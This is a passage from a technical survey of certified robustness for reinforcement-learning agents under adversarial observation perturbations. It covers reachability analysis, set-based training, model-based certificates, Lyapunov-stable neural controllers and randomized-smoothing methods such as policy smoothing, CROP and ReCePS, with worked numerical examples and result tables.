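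When CARRL assumed a larger ε, the agent kept farther from the other agent and had fewer collisions. Its reward under attack rose until the assumed ε reached about 0.1 metres but fell sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2 metres, the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

Lütjens and colleagues suspect that a large ε includes states far from the training data, where the network's Q-values are inaccurate. They add that even perfect Q-values might not prevent this behaviour, because an agent that sees a possible collision in every direction may stop or flee.

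On a task where a cart must balance a pole for 200 steps, an attack of size 0.075 reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with an assumed ε of 0.1 brought it back to 200. On Pong, where the attacker moved the ball down by up to seven pixels, CARRL could run the network on every possible ball position and needed no relaxation. In all three tasks, CARRL worked best against an attacker when its assumed ε was close to the attacker's real budget. If the assumed ε is smaller than the real budget, the certificate no longer holds.

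CARRL doesn't need a robust auxiliary loss in these tasks, although ordinary networks usually have very loose bounds. The navigation network has only two hidden layers of 64 units, and only two of its inputs are uncertain. Everett and colleagues tried a tighter but slower relaxation, which led to the same action more than 99% of the time when ε was below 0.1. Computing the fast bounds took 1.85 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.30 for the network alone. An Atari agent is a much harder case when every pixel of its input may change. The Pong test avoided this case because the attacker could move only the ball.

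### A bound on the network's estimate

CARRL's certificate bounds the network's Q-values, which are only estimates of return. Everett and colleagues assume that training has made the network equal to the optimal Q-function, and they acknowledge that real training won't achieve this exactly. If every Q-value is within α of the correct one, the bound on the loss grows by 2α, so with α = 0.1 the example's bound rises from 0.4 to 0.6. This correction doesn't change which action CARRL picks. Ensuring that a deep network converges remains an open problem.

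Even with correct Q-values, the lower bound is not a guaranteed return. An optimal Q-value of 0.5 means that the agent can expect a return of 0.5 if it acts optimally from then on, which requires knowing the true state. CARRL has to keep choosing actions without knowing that state, and each choice may lower the return.

If the Q-values are correct, the expected return falls short of the optimum by at most the expected discounted sum of the certified losses along the attacked run. This bound can quickly become uninformative. In the navigation task, the return always lies between −0.25 and 1, so the agent can never lose more than 1.25, but four steps with a certified loss of 0.4 each already add up to about 1.6. The sum is also hard to know in advance because it depends on which states the agent reaches under attack. Bounding it before the run requires a proof that accounts for the environment's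 dynamics as well as the network.

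## Certificates that use a model of the environment

To bound an agent's return before the agent acts, a verifier needs a model of how each action changes the environment. For an Atari game, the verifier can run the game and try every action an attacker might force the agent to take. A robot's torque can take infinitely many values, so the verifier can't try them all. It uses equations of the robot's motion to track whole sets of states at once.

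### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the system could be in at each step. The verifier starts with the set of possible starting states and widens it by the perturbation budget to cover all the observations the agent might receive. It bounds the policy's actions over those observations, then bounds the next state over all the states and actions, which gives the starting set for the next step. If none of the sets touches an unsafe region, the agent is safe up to the last step for any attack within the budget. Adding up the lowest reward in each set gives a lower bound on the return.

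Each set must contain every possible state, so it usually contains some impossible ones too, and the verifier carries these forward. Suppose a controller has to bring a position x to 0. The next position is x + 0.1u, and the policy outputs u = −x, so the position shrinks to 0.9x at every step. From anywhere in [−1, 1], it is within 0.35 of zero after ten steps.

An interval-based verifier first computes that u lies in [−1, 1], then that x + 0.1u lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. The position could reach 1.1 only if x and u were both 1, but the policy outputs −1 when x is 1. IBP has the same error inside a network when it ignores that two units depend on the same input. Here the error recurs at every step and widens the interval by 10% each time. After ten steps the interval is [−2.59, 2.59], and after 50 it is about [−117, 117], although the true position is then within 0.01 of zero.

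One remedy is to split the starting set. The verifier's bound after one step is [−1, 1] with two halves and [−0.95, 0.95] with four pieces. But splitting each coordinate into four produces 4,096 pieces for a state with six coordinates and 65,536 for one with eight.

Another remedy is to use sets that record how quantities depend on each other, such as zonotopes. Each point in a zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x is β, where β can be anything from −1 to 1, so the policy's output is −β and the next position is β − 0.1β = 0.9β, which is exact. Nonlinear functions, such as a ReLU or the sine in a pendulum's equations, still need an approximation, and each approximation adds a generator to cover its error.

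Observation errors also limit what anyone can prove. If an attacker can shift the observed position by up to 0.1 at every step, the controller is no longer guaranteed to reach zero. Each step turns a set of radius r into one of radius 0.9r + 0.01, so the radius converges to 0.1. This limit is tight, because an attacker who always shows the position 0.1 too low can hold the true position at 0.1.

### Training on whole sets

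In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train policies for which these sets stay small. They start from DDPG, which trains an actor (the policy network) and a critic. At each training step, their method builds a zonotope of all observations within ε of the true one and passes it through the actor. The output zonotope contains every action an attacker could cause. The agent takes the action at the centre of this zonotope, plus the usual exploration noise.

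In the simpler version of the method, the actor's loss for one state amounts to

L = −Q(s, c) + (η/ε) Σⱼ ln dⱼ

where c is the centre of the action zonotope, dⱼ is its width along the action's j-th coordinate, and η is a weight. The first term is the ordinary DDPG objective, and the second shrinks the set of actions. With the published settings, η and ε are both 0.1, so η/ε is 1. Halving the width of one coordinate then lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, whether the width falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. RADIAL's overlap loss stops once the gap between actions is wide enough, but this penalty always rewards a smaller set. Only the Q-value term keeps the actor from ignoring its observations altogether.

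The fuller version also passes the sets of observations and actions through the critic, which gives a range of Q-values. The critic's loss is half the squared error at the centre of this range plus a penalty on the logarithm of its width. The actor's penalty combines the width of the action set with the width of the Q-value range, so a wide action set is penalised less where it barely changes the estimated return. Too much weight on the critic's penalty flattened the critic's estimates and slowed training.

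Wendl and colleagues ran experiments on four small tasks: a drone that moves only up and down, an inverted pendulum, a vehicle that has to pass an obstacle, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The tasks have states with two to six coordinates. The reward in each task falls as the distance from the goal grows, so the farthest points in the reachable sets give a lower bound on the discounted return. They computed the sets with CORA, a toolbox for reachability analysis, and averaged their results over five training runs.

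CORA could verify the set-trained agents at perturbation budgets up to nine times as large as for the other agents. Agents trained on either a naive or a gradient-based attack did better than ordinary DDPG agents under that attack, but their guaranteed returns were no higher. Wendl and colleagues conclude that training on attacks doesn't produce verifiable agents. However, they didn't test any other agent trained on guaranteed bounds, such as SA-DDPG with convex relaxation, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from zonotopes and how much would come from any training on bounds.

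Set-based training also made verification faster. On the obstacle task, CORA took 423 seconds to verify an ordinary agent and 2 seconds to verify a set-trained one. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, took 130 and 21 seconds, respectively. Two other tools could verify only the set-trained agent, one in about 4 seconds and the other in 32 minutes.

The simpler version produced cautious agents. The vertical drone flew more slowly to its target, and its guaranteed return was lower than with the fuller version when the perturbation budget was small. On this task, training took 1.8 times as long as ordinary DDPG with the simpler version and five times as long with the fuller version.

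No existing toolbox could compute reachable sets for Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues could test their Hopper agents only with random noise and the MAD attack. In these tests, their agents did better than ordinary agents.

### Learning the model as well

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, presents CAROL, a method that handles robots like Hopper by training a second neural network to predict the next state and reward. CAROL follows sets of states through the policy and this learned model using an abstract interpreter, a program that runs a calculation on sets of values instead of single values. Each set is a box, with one interval for each coordinate.

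A worst-case rollout starts from one sampled state. At each step, the interpreter widens the box of possible states by the perturbation budget, computes a box of actions, and passes the states and actions through the model. It then widens the predicted states and rewards by an allowance ε_E for the model's error, and adds the reward interval to a running total. After T steps, the lower end of the total is the rollout's worst-case return. CAROL samples the random noise in advance and uses the same values for the whole box. This requires noise that doesn't depend on the state or action. CAROL then averages the worst-case returns over many rollouts.

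Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a system that has one coordinate and starts at 1. The next state is s + a plus random noise with mean zero, the reward is s + a, and the policy outputs whatever it observes. Without an attack, two steps earn a total of 6 on average. Now suppose an attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The noise averages out, so the following ranges omit it. The first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second observation and action then lie in [1, 3], and the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The average return is therefore between 4 and 8. The lower bound is exact here, because an attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the average return to 4.

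For training, CAROL adds a worst-case term to the policy's ordinary loss:

L = L_normal + λ (R₀ − R_min − Δ)

R₀ is the return the model predicts without an attack, R_min is the lower bound on return from the worst-case rollout, and Δ is the largest loss of return the designer will accept. As in IBP training, the optimizer can follow the gradient of R_min, which here passes back through the model to the policy's weights. The weight λ rises while the gap R₀ − R_min exceeds Δ and falls when the gap is below Δ, much as in the later RaC methods.

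In the experiments, training rollouts were only one step long, so the worst-case term penalized the drop in predicted reward at that step but not later drops caused by reaching a worse state. Only the evaluation used longer rollouts, with tighter linear bounds instead of plain IBP.

### Certified and attacked returns

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah and Ant. They trained with budgets of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified at 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller, because the bounds grow too loose over several steps at the larger budgets. Even at 1/255, CAROL could not give a good certified return once the horizon reached 10 steps on Ant or 20 on Half-Cheetah, while an episode in these tasks can last 1,000 steps. They could certify Walker2d over longer horizons when they set the allowance for model error to zero.

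CAROL had higher certified returns than the same learning algorithm without the worst-case term. To compare CAROL with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which don't learn a model, the researchers trained five separate models on data from random policies and certified every agent with them. CAROL again had the highest certified returns. These models may be less accurate for trained agents, though, because a robot that moves at random rarely reaches the states that a running robot passes through.

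The table gives the nominal return and the return under the MAD attack at the training budget, averaged over 100 episodes. CAROL builds on MBPO, which trains a policy largely on simulated runs in a learned model.

| Task | ε | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
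| Half-Cheetah | 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

CAROL has the highest return under attack on Half-Cheetah and Ant, but on Ant its lead over SA-PPO is far smaller than the variation between episodes. Certified training evidently didn't reduce return much on these tasks. The figures are weak evidence of robustness, though, because MAD was the only attack used, and agents that withstand MAD can still perform very poorly against a learned attacker.

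### How model error weakens the bound

A worst-case rollout proves something about the learned model. To connect it to the real environment, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri assume that the model's prediction is within ε_E of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ_E at each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case return R then satisfies

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var / (δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)^T] · C

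R̂ is the average over N worst-case rollouts of T steps, and Var is the variance across those rollouts. The first subtracted term allows for sampling error. For 25 rollouts with a standard deviation of 10, it is 8.9 at 95% confidence.

The last term covers cases where the model's error exceeds ε_E. In the experiments δ_E was 0.1, so the factor in square brackets is 0.65 for a horizon of 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. C depends on the largest error the model could make and on how quickly errors grow from step to step. If each error grows by 10% per step, extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 makes C more than 20,000 times as large.

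The certified returns in the experiments are values of R̂, before either subtraction. They include the allowance ε_E at each step, but they are not the lower bounds that the theorem guarantees.

The theorem also needs an error limit that holds at every state and action, including those an attacker might steer the robot towards. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the error over the whole space is very difficult, and they estimated ε_E from states that random policies visited.

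The formula for C also appears to give too small a value. Its proof accounts for how an error in the state changes the policy's action, but not for how the error carries over directly into the next state. Suppose the model predicts that the next state is s + a, while the real system also drifts by d at every step. The policy always outputs 0, and the reward is −s. Starting from zero, the true return over ten steps is −45d, while the model predicts 0. The formula gives C = 9d, which is less than the 45d difference between the two returns.

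### Safety when the true state is known in training

A driving agent may receive a camera image, but collisions depend on the vehicles' true positions and can't be defined in terms of pixels. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses these positions during training, when they are available from the simulator, even though the agent receives only images afterwards. Its approach, partially supervised reinforcement learning (PSRL), splits the policy into a perception network g, which predicts the positions of the two nearest vehicles from the image, and a Q-network, which chooses an action from the predicted positions.

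They certify safety instead of return because they expect attacks to be rare. During an attack, avoiding a crash matters much more than driving efficiently.

Their verifier looks for the largest pixel budget ε at which no attack can cause a collision within a fixed number of steps. It begins with a small ε and a known starting state. It bounds the positions that g could predict for any image within ε of the true image, then uses bounds on the Q-values over those positions to find the actions an attacker might force. It simulates each of these actions from the true state and repeats the calculation on the image of every new state. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, the verifier moves on to a larger ε. Otherwise it returns the last ε that passed.

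This search resembles the one for the absolute worst-case reward, but it checks for collisions instead of summing rewards. The tree of action sequences also grows exponentially, but only a few actions were possible in most states. With a horizon of 10 steps, the search visited less than 0.01% of the full tree.

Wu and colleagues propose two forms of adversarial training, both based on IBP. PSRL-AT trains the two networks separately. The Q-network gets RADIAL's overlap loss, and the perception network gets

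L_g = ‖g̲(o) − s‖² + ‖ḡ(o) − s‖²

where s is the true state and g̲ and ḡ are the guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the prediction. If another car is really 20 metres away and the bounds are 18 and 23 metres, the loss is 2² + 3² = 13. Reducing it pulls both bounds towards the true distance, so the prediction becomes more accurate as well as more stable.

PSRL-Hybrid first applies RADIAL's loss to the two networks as a single policy, so the gradient passes from the Q-values back through the perception network. It then updates the perception network again with L_g. The perception network learns from the RADIAL step which errors affect the choice of action, and the L_g step keeps its predictions close to the true positions.

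The researchers tested these methods on three simulated driving tasks (a three-lane motorway, a two-way road and a motorway exit) and certified horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. Agents without adversarial training drove well but had no meaningful safety certificate. Agents trained on PGD attacks had no meaningful certificate either. PSRL-Hybrid did consistently well on both nominal reward and certified safety, while RADIAL and PSRL-AT were best in some cases and fairly poor in others. PSRL-AT had by far the most accurate position estimates.

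A certificate of this kind holds for one starting state and assumes that the simulator predicts the result of every action exactly. On the simulated motorway, the other cars travel at constant speed. If a real driver brakes, the car enters states that the search did not check.

### Lyapunov functions

All the proofs so far cover a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function can cover unlimited time with a condition on a single step. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, and which falls at every step:

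V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

Here x′ is the next state under the policy, and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step, so after 100 steps it is below 0.003% of its starting value. For the functions used here, this forces the state towards the goal. In the one-dimensional example, V(x) = x² works because the next position is 0.9x, which gives V(x′) = 0.81V(x).

The condition usually holds only near the goal. For example, a drone that starts upside down with weak motors may never recover. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the goal. To certify part of this region, a verifier takes a box B of states and a threshold ρ, and proves that from every state x in B with V(x) < ρ, V decreases and the next state x′ is still in B. Then V(x′) < ρ as well, so the same proof applies to x′ and to every state after it.

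*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of the condition for neural network controllers. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B, then certified only the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fitted inside B. If the one-dimensional example is extended to two dimensions, with B a square of side 2, the earlier methods can certify only a circle of area 3.14, although every point in the square, whose area is 4, stays inside it and moves to the goal. The difference was larger on harder systems. For a drone in a vertical plane, a search always found states in B where V rose, so the earlier condition could not hold.

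### Counterexamples in training and a proof afterwards

Yang, Dai and colleagues train the controller and V together. The formula for V guarantees that it is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere, so training only has to make it fall. They measure how badly a state violates the condition by

v(x) = min{ max[0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)] + c₀H(x′), ρ − V(x) }

where H(x′) is how far the next state lies outside B, and c₀ is a weight. A positive value is a violation. Suppose V(x) = x², ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, and a poor controller moves the state from 0.5 to 0.6. V should have fallen from 0.25 to 0.225 but rose to 0.36, so the violation is 0.135. At x = 1.2, ρ − V(x) is negative, so the controller can do anything there without a penalty.

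Training alternates between searching for counterexamples and removing them. PGD looks for states in B with a large violation and adds them to a growing collection. The optimizer then reduces

L = Σ max(0, v) + c₁ L_region + c₂ ‖θ‖₁ + c₃ L_obs

The sum runs over the collected counterexamples, and the other three terms are auxiliary losses. L_region penalizes V above ρ at chosen states that the certified region should include. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, ‖θ‖₁, keeps the networks from reacting too strongly to their inputs, which makes the later proof easier. L_obs penalizes errors in the state estimate that another network provides when the controller can't measure the whole state.

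PGD can miss counterexamples, so training alone proves nothing. After training, a verifier runs branch-and-bound once over all of B. It splits the box of states instead of individual ReLUs, which is practical because the state has few coordinates. If the proof fails, the verifier tries a smaller ρ.

Yang, Dai and colleagues verified controllers for a pendulum in 33 seconds, a path-following vehicle in 39 seconds, and a drone moving in a vertical plane in 1.1 hours. They also gave what they describe as the first formal proofs for neural controllers that receive only part of the state. One controls a pendulum using only its angle. The other controls a drone using distances measured along six lidar beams, and took 8.9 hours to verify.

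### Training on a bound for every state

Controllers trained on counterexamples tend to have loose bounds, as PGD-trained image classifiers do. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore put the bound into the loss. Their method, CT-BaB, divides B into many small boxes. Leaving out a small safety margin, its loss is

L = average over boxes of [ max(0, v̄) + λ max(0, v_PGD) ] + L_region

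where v̄ is a guaranteed upper bound on the violation anywhere in a box and v_PGD is the largest violation that PGD finds there. The combination resembles MTL-IBP, which also adds an attacked loss to a verified one. L_region takes effect when too few randomly chosen states have V below ρ, and then pushes V down. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave almost no region to certify.

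The boxes here have to cover every state in B, whereas a robust image classifier needs bounds only for a small neighbourhood of each image. Bounds on large boxes are too loose, but using small boxes everywhere would waste computation on the easy parts. After each pass through the data, CT-BaB halves every box on which the bound still allows a violation, cutting along the coordinate that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves. For the drone in a vertical plane, training began with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million. At the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6% of the boxes, and the verifier later proved it on the rest by splitting them further.

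The table compares the two methods. Each cell gives the certified region as a share of B, calculated from the published volumes, followed by the verification time. A dash means no result was available.

| System | Coordinates | Yang, Dai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 41% / 33 s | 88% / 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 33% / 25 s | 79% / 2.2 s |
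| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 51% / 39 s | 58% / 3.0 s |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 29% / 34 s | 39% / 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 27% / 94 s | 52% / 5.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 8.4% / 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 0.9% / 16 s |
| Drone | 6 | 0.06% / 1.1 h | 1.0% / 49 s |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 0.0007% / 8.9 h | 0.11% / 0.8 h |

CT-BaB produces larger regions and faster proofs on every system that both methods handled. The proofs are faster partly because the verifier starts from the boxes from training. Without those boxes, it had not finished verifying the lidar drone after 12 hours. Training with CT-BaB often takes longer, but the total time for the lidar drone was lower.

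Volumes exaggerate differences when the state has many coordinates. The certified region for the lidar drone is 164 times as large as before, which is equivalent to making it about 1.9 times as wide along each of the eight coordinates. The percentages also fall quickly for this reason, since a region that spans half of B along each coordinate fills only 0.4% of it.

A proof also depends on the program that checks it. Earlier work had reported a verified controller for the vertical take-off aircraft, but Yang, Dai and colleagues found that its verification code had skipped parts of B. After they fixed the mistake, the earlier method could no longer train a controller that passed.

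The main obstacle is still the number of coordinates. None of these systems has more than eight, whereas Ant has 111. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting on the network's internal units as well as the state might help with larger systems.

### False sensors and wrong equations

These Lyapunov certificates don't cover an attacker who changes the observations. Most of the controllers receive the exact state. For the lidar drone and the pendulum whose sensor measures only its angle, the initial state estimate may be wrong, but the sensor readings are exact.

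With an attacker added, the verifier would have to prove that V falls for every observation the attacker could show, which is impossible near the goal. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push the position away from zero whenever it gets there. The verifier could prove at most that the position comes arbitrarily close to the interval [−0.1, 0.1] and, once inside, stays there.

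Small errors in the equations have a similar effect. Suppose a steady wind that the model omits moves the position by 0.01 at every step. The position converges to 0 in the proof, but the real position converges to 0.1, where the controller's correction of 0.01 cancels the wind. Reachable sets computed without the wind are also wrong. If the system starts at exactly 0, they contain only 0, even though the wind moves the system away from it.

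Engineers can guard against this by adding an unknown disturbance to the model and proving the property for every disturbance within fixed limits. Wendl and colleagues point to methods that set such limits from data, so that the model's reachable sets contain all the measurements taken from the real system. The system could still meet a stronger wind than any on record. Wider limits would cover it, but they also enlarge every reachable set, so the verifier may no longer be able to prove that the system is safe.

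## Certificates from random noise on the observations

Randomized smoothing can certify a policy without accurate equations for the environment or a network small enough to bound, both of which are needed by a verifier that follows sets of states. The agent adds random noise to each observation before it acts, and a tester runs many episodes and measures the fraction in which the return reaches a target. A theorem then bounds how far an attacker can lower that fraction.

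### One noisy decision

Suppose the agent adds an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its observation, and that it then picks "up" with probability p. If an attacker shifts the observation by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm, the agent still picks "up" with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

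The noisy observations form a round cloud centred on the true one, and the attack moves the whole cloud. If p = 0.95, the network picks something other than "up" on 5% of the cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the attacker gains most if that 5% lies directly in the path of the shift, beyond a flat boundary 1.645σ from the centre. After a shift of σ, the boundary is only 0.645σ from the new centre, and 74% of the cloud is still on the "up" side.

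Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this argument to certify image classifiers. It treats the network as a black box, so the bound doesn't get looser as the network gets deeper.

### An attacker who watches the agent

Treating all the observations in a run as one long input extends the certificates to episodes if the attacker fixes all its perturbations in advance. However, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that an attacker can adapt to what has already happened.

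In a two-step episode, an agent might brake at the first step if its noisy observation is high, which lets the attacker infer something about the noise from its action. If the attacker then shifts the second observation only when the agent brakes, part of the cloud of noisy observations moves and the rest stays where it was. The cloud is no longer round, so the argument about a flat boundary no longer applies.

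Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula still holds. Suppose a smoothed policy reaches a target return with probability p when there is no attack. If all the perturbations in an episode, taken together, have an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the policy still reaches the target with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). With p = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.74 for ε = σ, 0.36 for ε = 2σ and 0.09 for ε = 3σ.

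The proof first shows that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one of the choices it might make does as much damage as the average. It then works backwards from the end of the episode. Once the attacker has chosen its perturbation at the second-to-last step, the budget left for the last step is fixed. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations. Using all of that length at the earlier step is therefore equally effective in the worst case. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to a single coordinate of the first observation, which reduces the problem to the earlier one-dimensional calculation.

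The worst case is taken over all environments and policies that reach the target with probability p, so altering the first frame isn't necessarily the best attack on Pong. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that meets the bound exactly, in which the agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. Improving the bound therefore requires more information about the game or the policy.

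The theorem holds for random environments, partial observations and policies with memory. Unlike certifying each step in turn, it also allows individual actions to change, as long as the return stays high enough.

### Expected return and sampling error

To bound the expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to every possible target return. Suppose that 5% of noisy runs earn 0, 45% earn 100 and 50% earn 200, for an average of 145. An attacker with ε = σ can lower the share of runs that earn at least 100 from 0.95 to no lower than 0.74, and the share that earn 200 from 0.50 to no lower than 0.16. The expected return under attack is therefore at least 100 × 0.74 + 100 × 0.16, or about 90.

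In practice, p is estimated from a sample. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and report bounds at 95% confidence, so at most one in 20 such calculations should give a bound that is too high. Suppose 9,500 of the episodes reach the target. A standard interval for a single proportion puts p at 0.946 or more, and the certified probability at ε = σ drops from 0.74 to 0.73. A bound on expected return requires limiting the sampling error at all targets at once. The inequality that guarantees this subtracts 0.0136 from every estimated share, which lowers the certified probability in the example to 0.70.

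The number of sampled runs also limits how large a budget one can certify. Even if all 10,000 runs succeed, they only establish that p is at least 0.9997, and the certified probability drops below one half at a budget of about 3.4σ. With 100 successful runs, it drops below one half at 1.9σ.

The smoothed agent needs only one noise draw per step, so it acts as fast as an ordinary agent. The extra computing time goes into the test runs. On Kumar and colleagues' hardware, 10,000 single rounds of Pong take a little over an hour, and 10,000 full games take at least ten hours.

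### Total budgets and pixel limits

Most of the attacks in earlier sections may change every pixel by up to 1/255 at every step. To compare that with a total ℓ2 budget, let e be the limit per pixel, d the number of pixels and T the number of steps. One step's perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most e√d, so the whole episode can use up to

e√(dT)

In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, a Pong frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels and a round lasts about 100 steps, so a round contains about 705,600 pixels. The attacker may alter each frame only once, when it arrives, and the altered frame then stays in the agent's memory. A limit of 1/255 per pixel therefore allows a total ℓ2 perturbation of √705,600/255 = 840/255, or about 3.3, over the round.

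Later experiments on Pong used noise with σ = 0.05 or 0.1, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. A total perturbation of 3.3 is 33 times the larger σ, far beyond what the bound can certify. Raising σ to 3.3 to match it would obscure the image. A total budget of 0.25, spread evenly over the round, changes each pixel by only about a thirteenth of 1/255.

Each kind of certificate covers some attacks that the other does not. With a total of 0.25, an attacker can change one pixel in one frame by 64 of the 255 brightness levels, which a certificate for 1/255 per pixel does not cover. Smoothing therefore suits rare or concentrated attacks better than attacks that change every pixel in every frame. The gap is smaller when observations are small. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, each observation has four numbers and an episode lasts up to 200 steps, so the factor is √800, or about 28,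 instead of 840.

### What policy smoothing could certify

Kumar and colleagues trained agents with noise on the observations and tested them on CartPole, Freeway, a single round of Pong, and Mountain Car. They added some randomness to the Atari games, because in a deterministic game an agent could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore what it observes.

They also designed an attack for a total budget. It leaves an observation alone unless it can force an action whose Q-value is well below the best action's, which saves the budget for steps where the attack can do more damage. On Pong and CartPole, undefended agents under this attack did worse than the certified lower bound for the smoothed agents. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their bounds guaranteed. As with the bounds on RoadRunner, this could mean that the certificate is loose or that the attack is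 weak. Attacking a smoothed agent is hard because the attacker can't know the next noise draw.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one side scores 21 goals. The bound has to hold even in environments where one perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong each round depends only slightly on the one before. An attacker who wants to spoil 25 rounds instead of one therefore needs about √25 = 5 times the total perturbation budget. The agent can't tolerate five times as much noise, so the certificate still only covers budgets up to a few times σ. As the game gets longer, the guarantee looks weaker compared with real attacks.

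### CROP's three certificates

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses noise to certify both the actions and the returns of agents that choose actions by Q-value. Its perturbation budget applies to each step separately, again in the ℓ2 norm.

The action certificate smooths the Q-values at one state. CROP adds many noise draws to the observation, averages the network's Q-values over them, and takes the action with the highest average. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the highest and second-highest averages, and all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, no perturbation smaller than

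r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) ]

can change the action. Suppose σ = 0.1, the averages are 8 and 6, and Q-values range from 0 to 10. The radius r is then 0.029. If the range is −20 to 20 instead, the same averages give a radius of only 0.007. Even the larger radius is far below 0.66, the ℓ2 norm of a 1/255 change to every pixel of a four-frame Atari input.

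The true range of a Q-network's outputs is unknown in advance, so CROP estimates it from a large set of states and clips Q-values to that range. The certificate therefore applies to the clipped network. Increasing the noise level σ makes the averaged Q-values change more slowly as the observation changes, but it also narrows the gap between the values of the two best actions, so the best σ depends on the game.

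The averages have sampling error too, so CROP uses a lower confidence limit for Q₁ and an upper one for Q₂. Each pair of limits covers only one state. One simple way to be 95% confident in all the certificates from a 500-step run is to compute each one at 99.99% confidence.

CROP's global certificate smooths the whole episode, as Kumar and colleagues do. If the attacker may use ε at each of H steps, its total is at most ε√H. CROP first bounds how quickly the expected return of the noisy policy can change, which limits the loss to

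√(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H / σ

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. For a game that pays 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, take 100 steps, a per-step budget of σ/10 and a win rate of 0.95. The total budget is σ, and the formula allows a loss of 0.80, which leaves a guaranteed win rate of 0.15. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives 0.74 for the same case.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be loose and also give a bound on percentiles. If the attack's total budget is σ, the median return under attack is at least the return that 84% of noisy runs reach without an attack. The percentile bound is often more useful because a few very high or low returns don't affect it.

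CROP's local certificate for returns searches over runs, as the absolute worst-case reward does, but it uses smoothed Q-values to find the actions a perturbation could cause. It therefore bounds the return of every run the attacker could produce, rather than the average return.

CROP evaluates agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving task. RADIAL gave the largest certificates on Freeway. On Pong the certified radius rose and fell periodically during play, so a defender could in principle concentrate on the vulnerable moments.

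### ReCePS and the lowest expected return

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected return in one calculation instead of going through a list of targets. The noisy policy produces a probability distribution over episodes. An attack shifts this distribution toward bad episodes, but the noise limits the size of the shift. ReCePS measures the shift with an f-divergence, a family that includes the total variation distance and the KL divergence. It then looks for the lowest expected return among all distributions within the limit.

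For example, when ε = σ the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(½) − 1 = 0.38. In the earlier example with returns of 0, 100 and 200, an attacker within this distance could at worst change the return from 200 to 0 in 38% of the episodes, which lowers the average from 145 to about 68. The targets gave a better bound of 90, because total variation describes how the noise restricts the attacker with only a single number. For ℓ2 budgets, ReCePS uses a divergence that fits Gaussian noise more closely.

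The search over distributions looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many. Convex duality turns it into a search over two numbers:

max over ν > 0 and η of ν [ η − E f\*(η + ε_D − J/ν) ]

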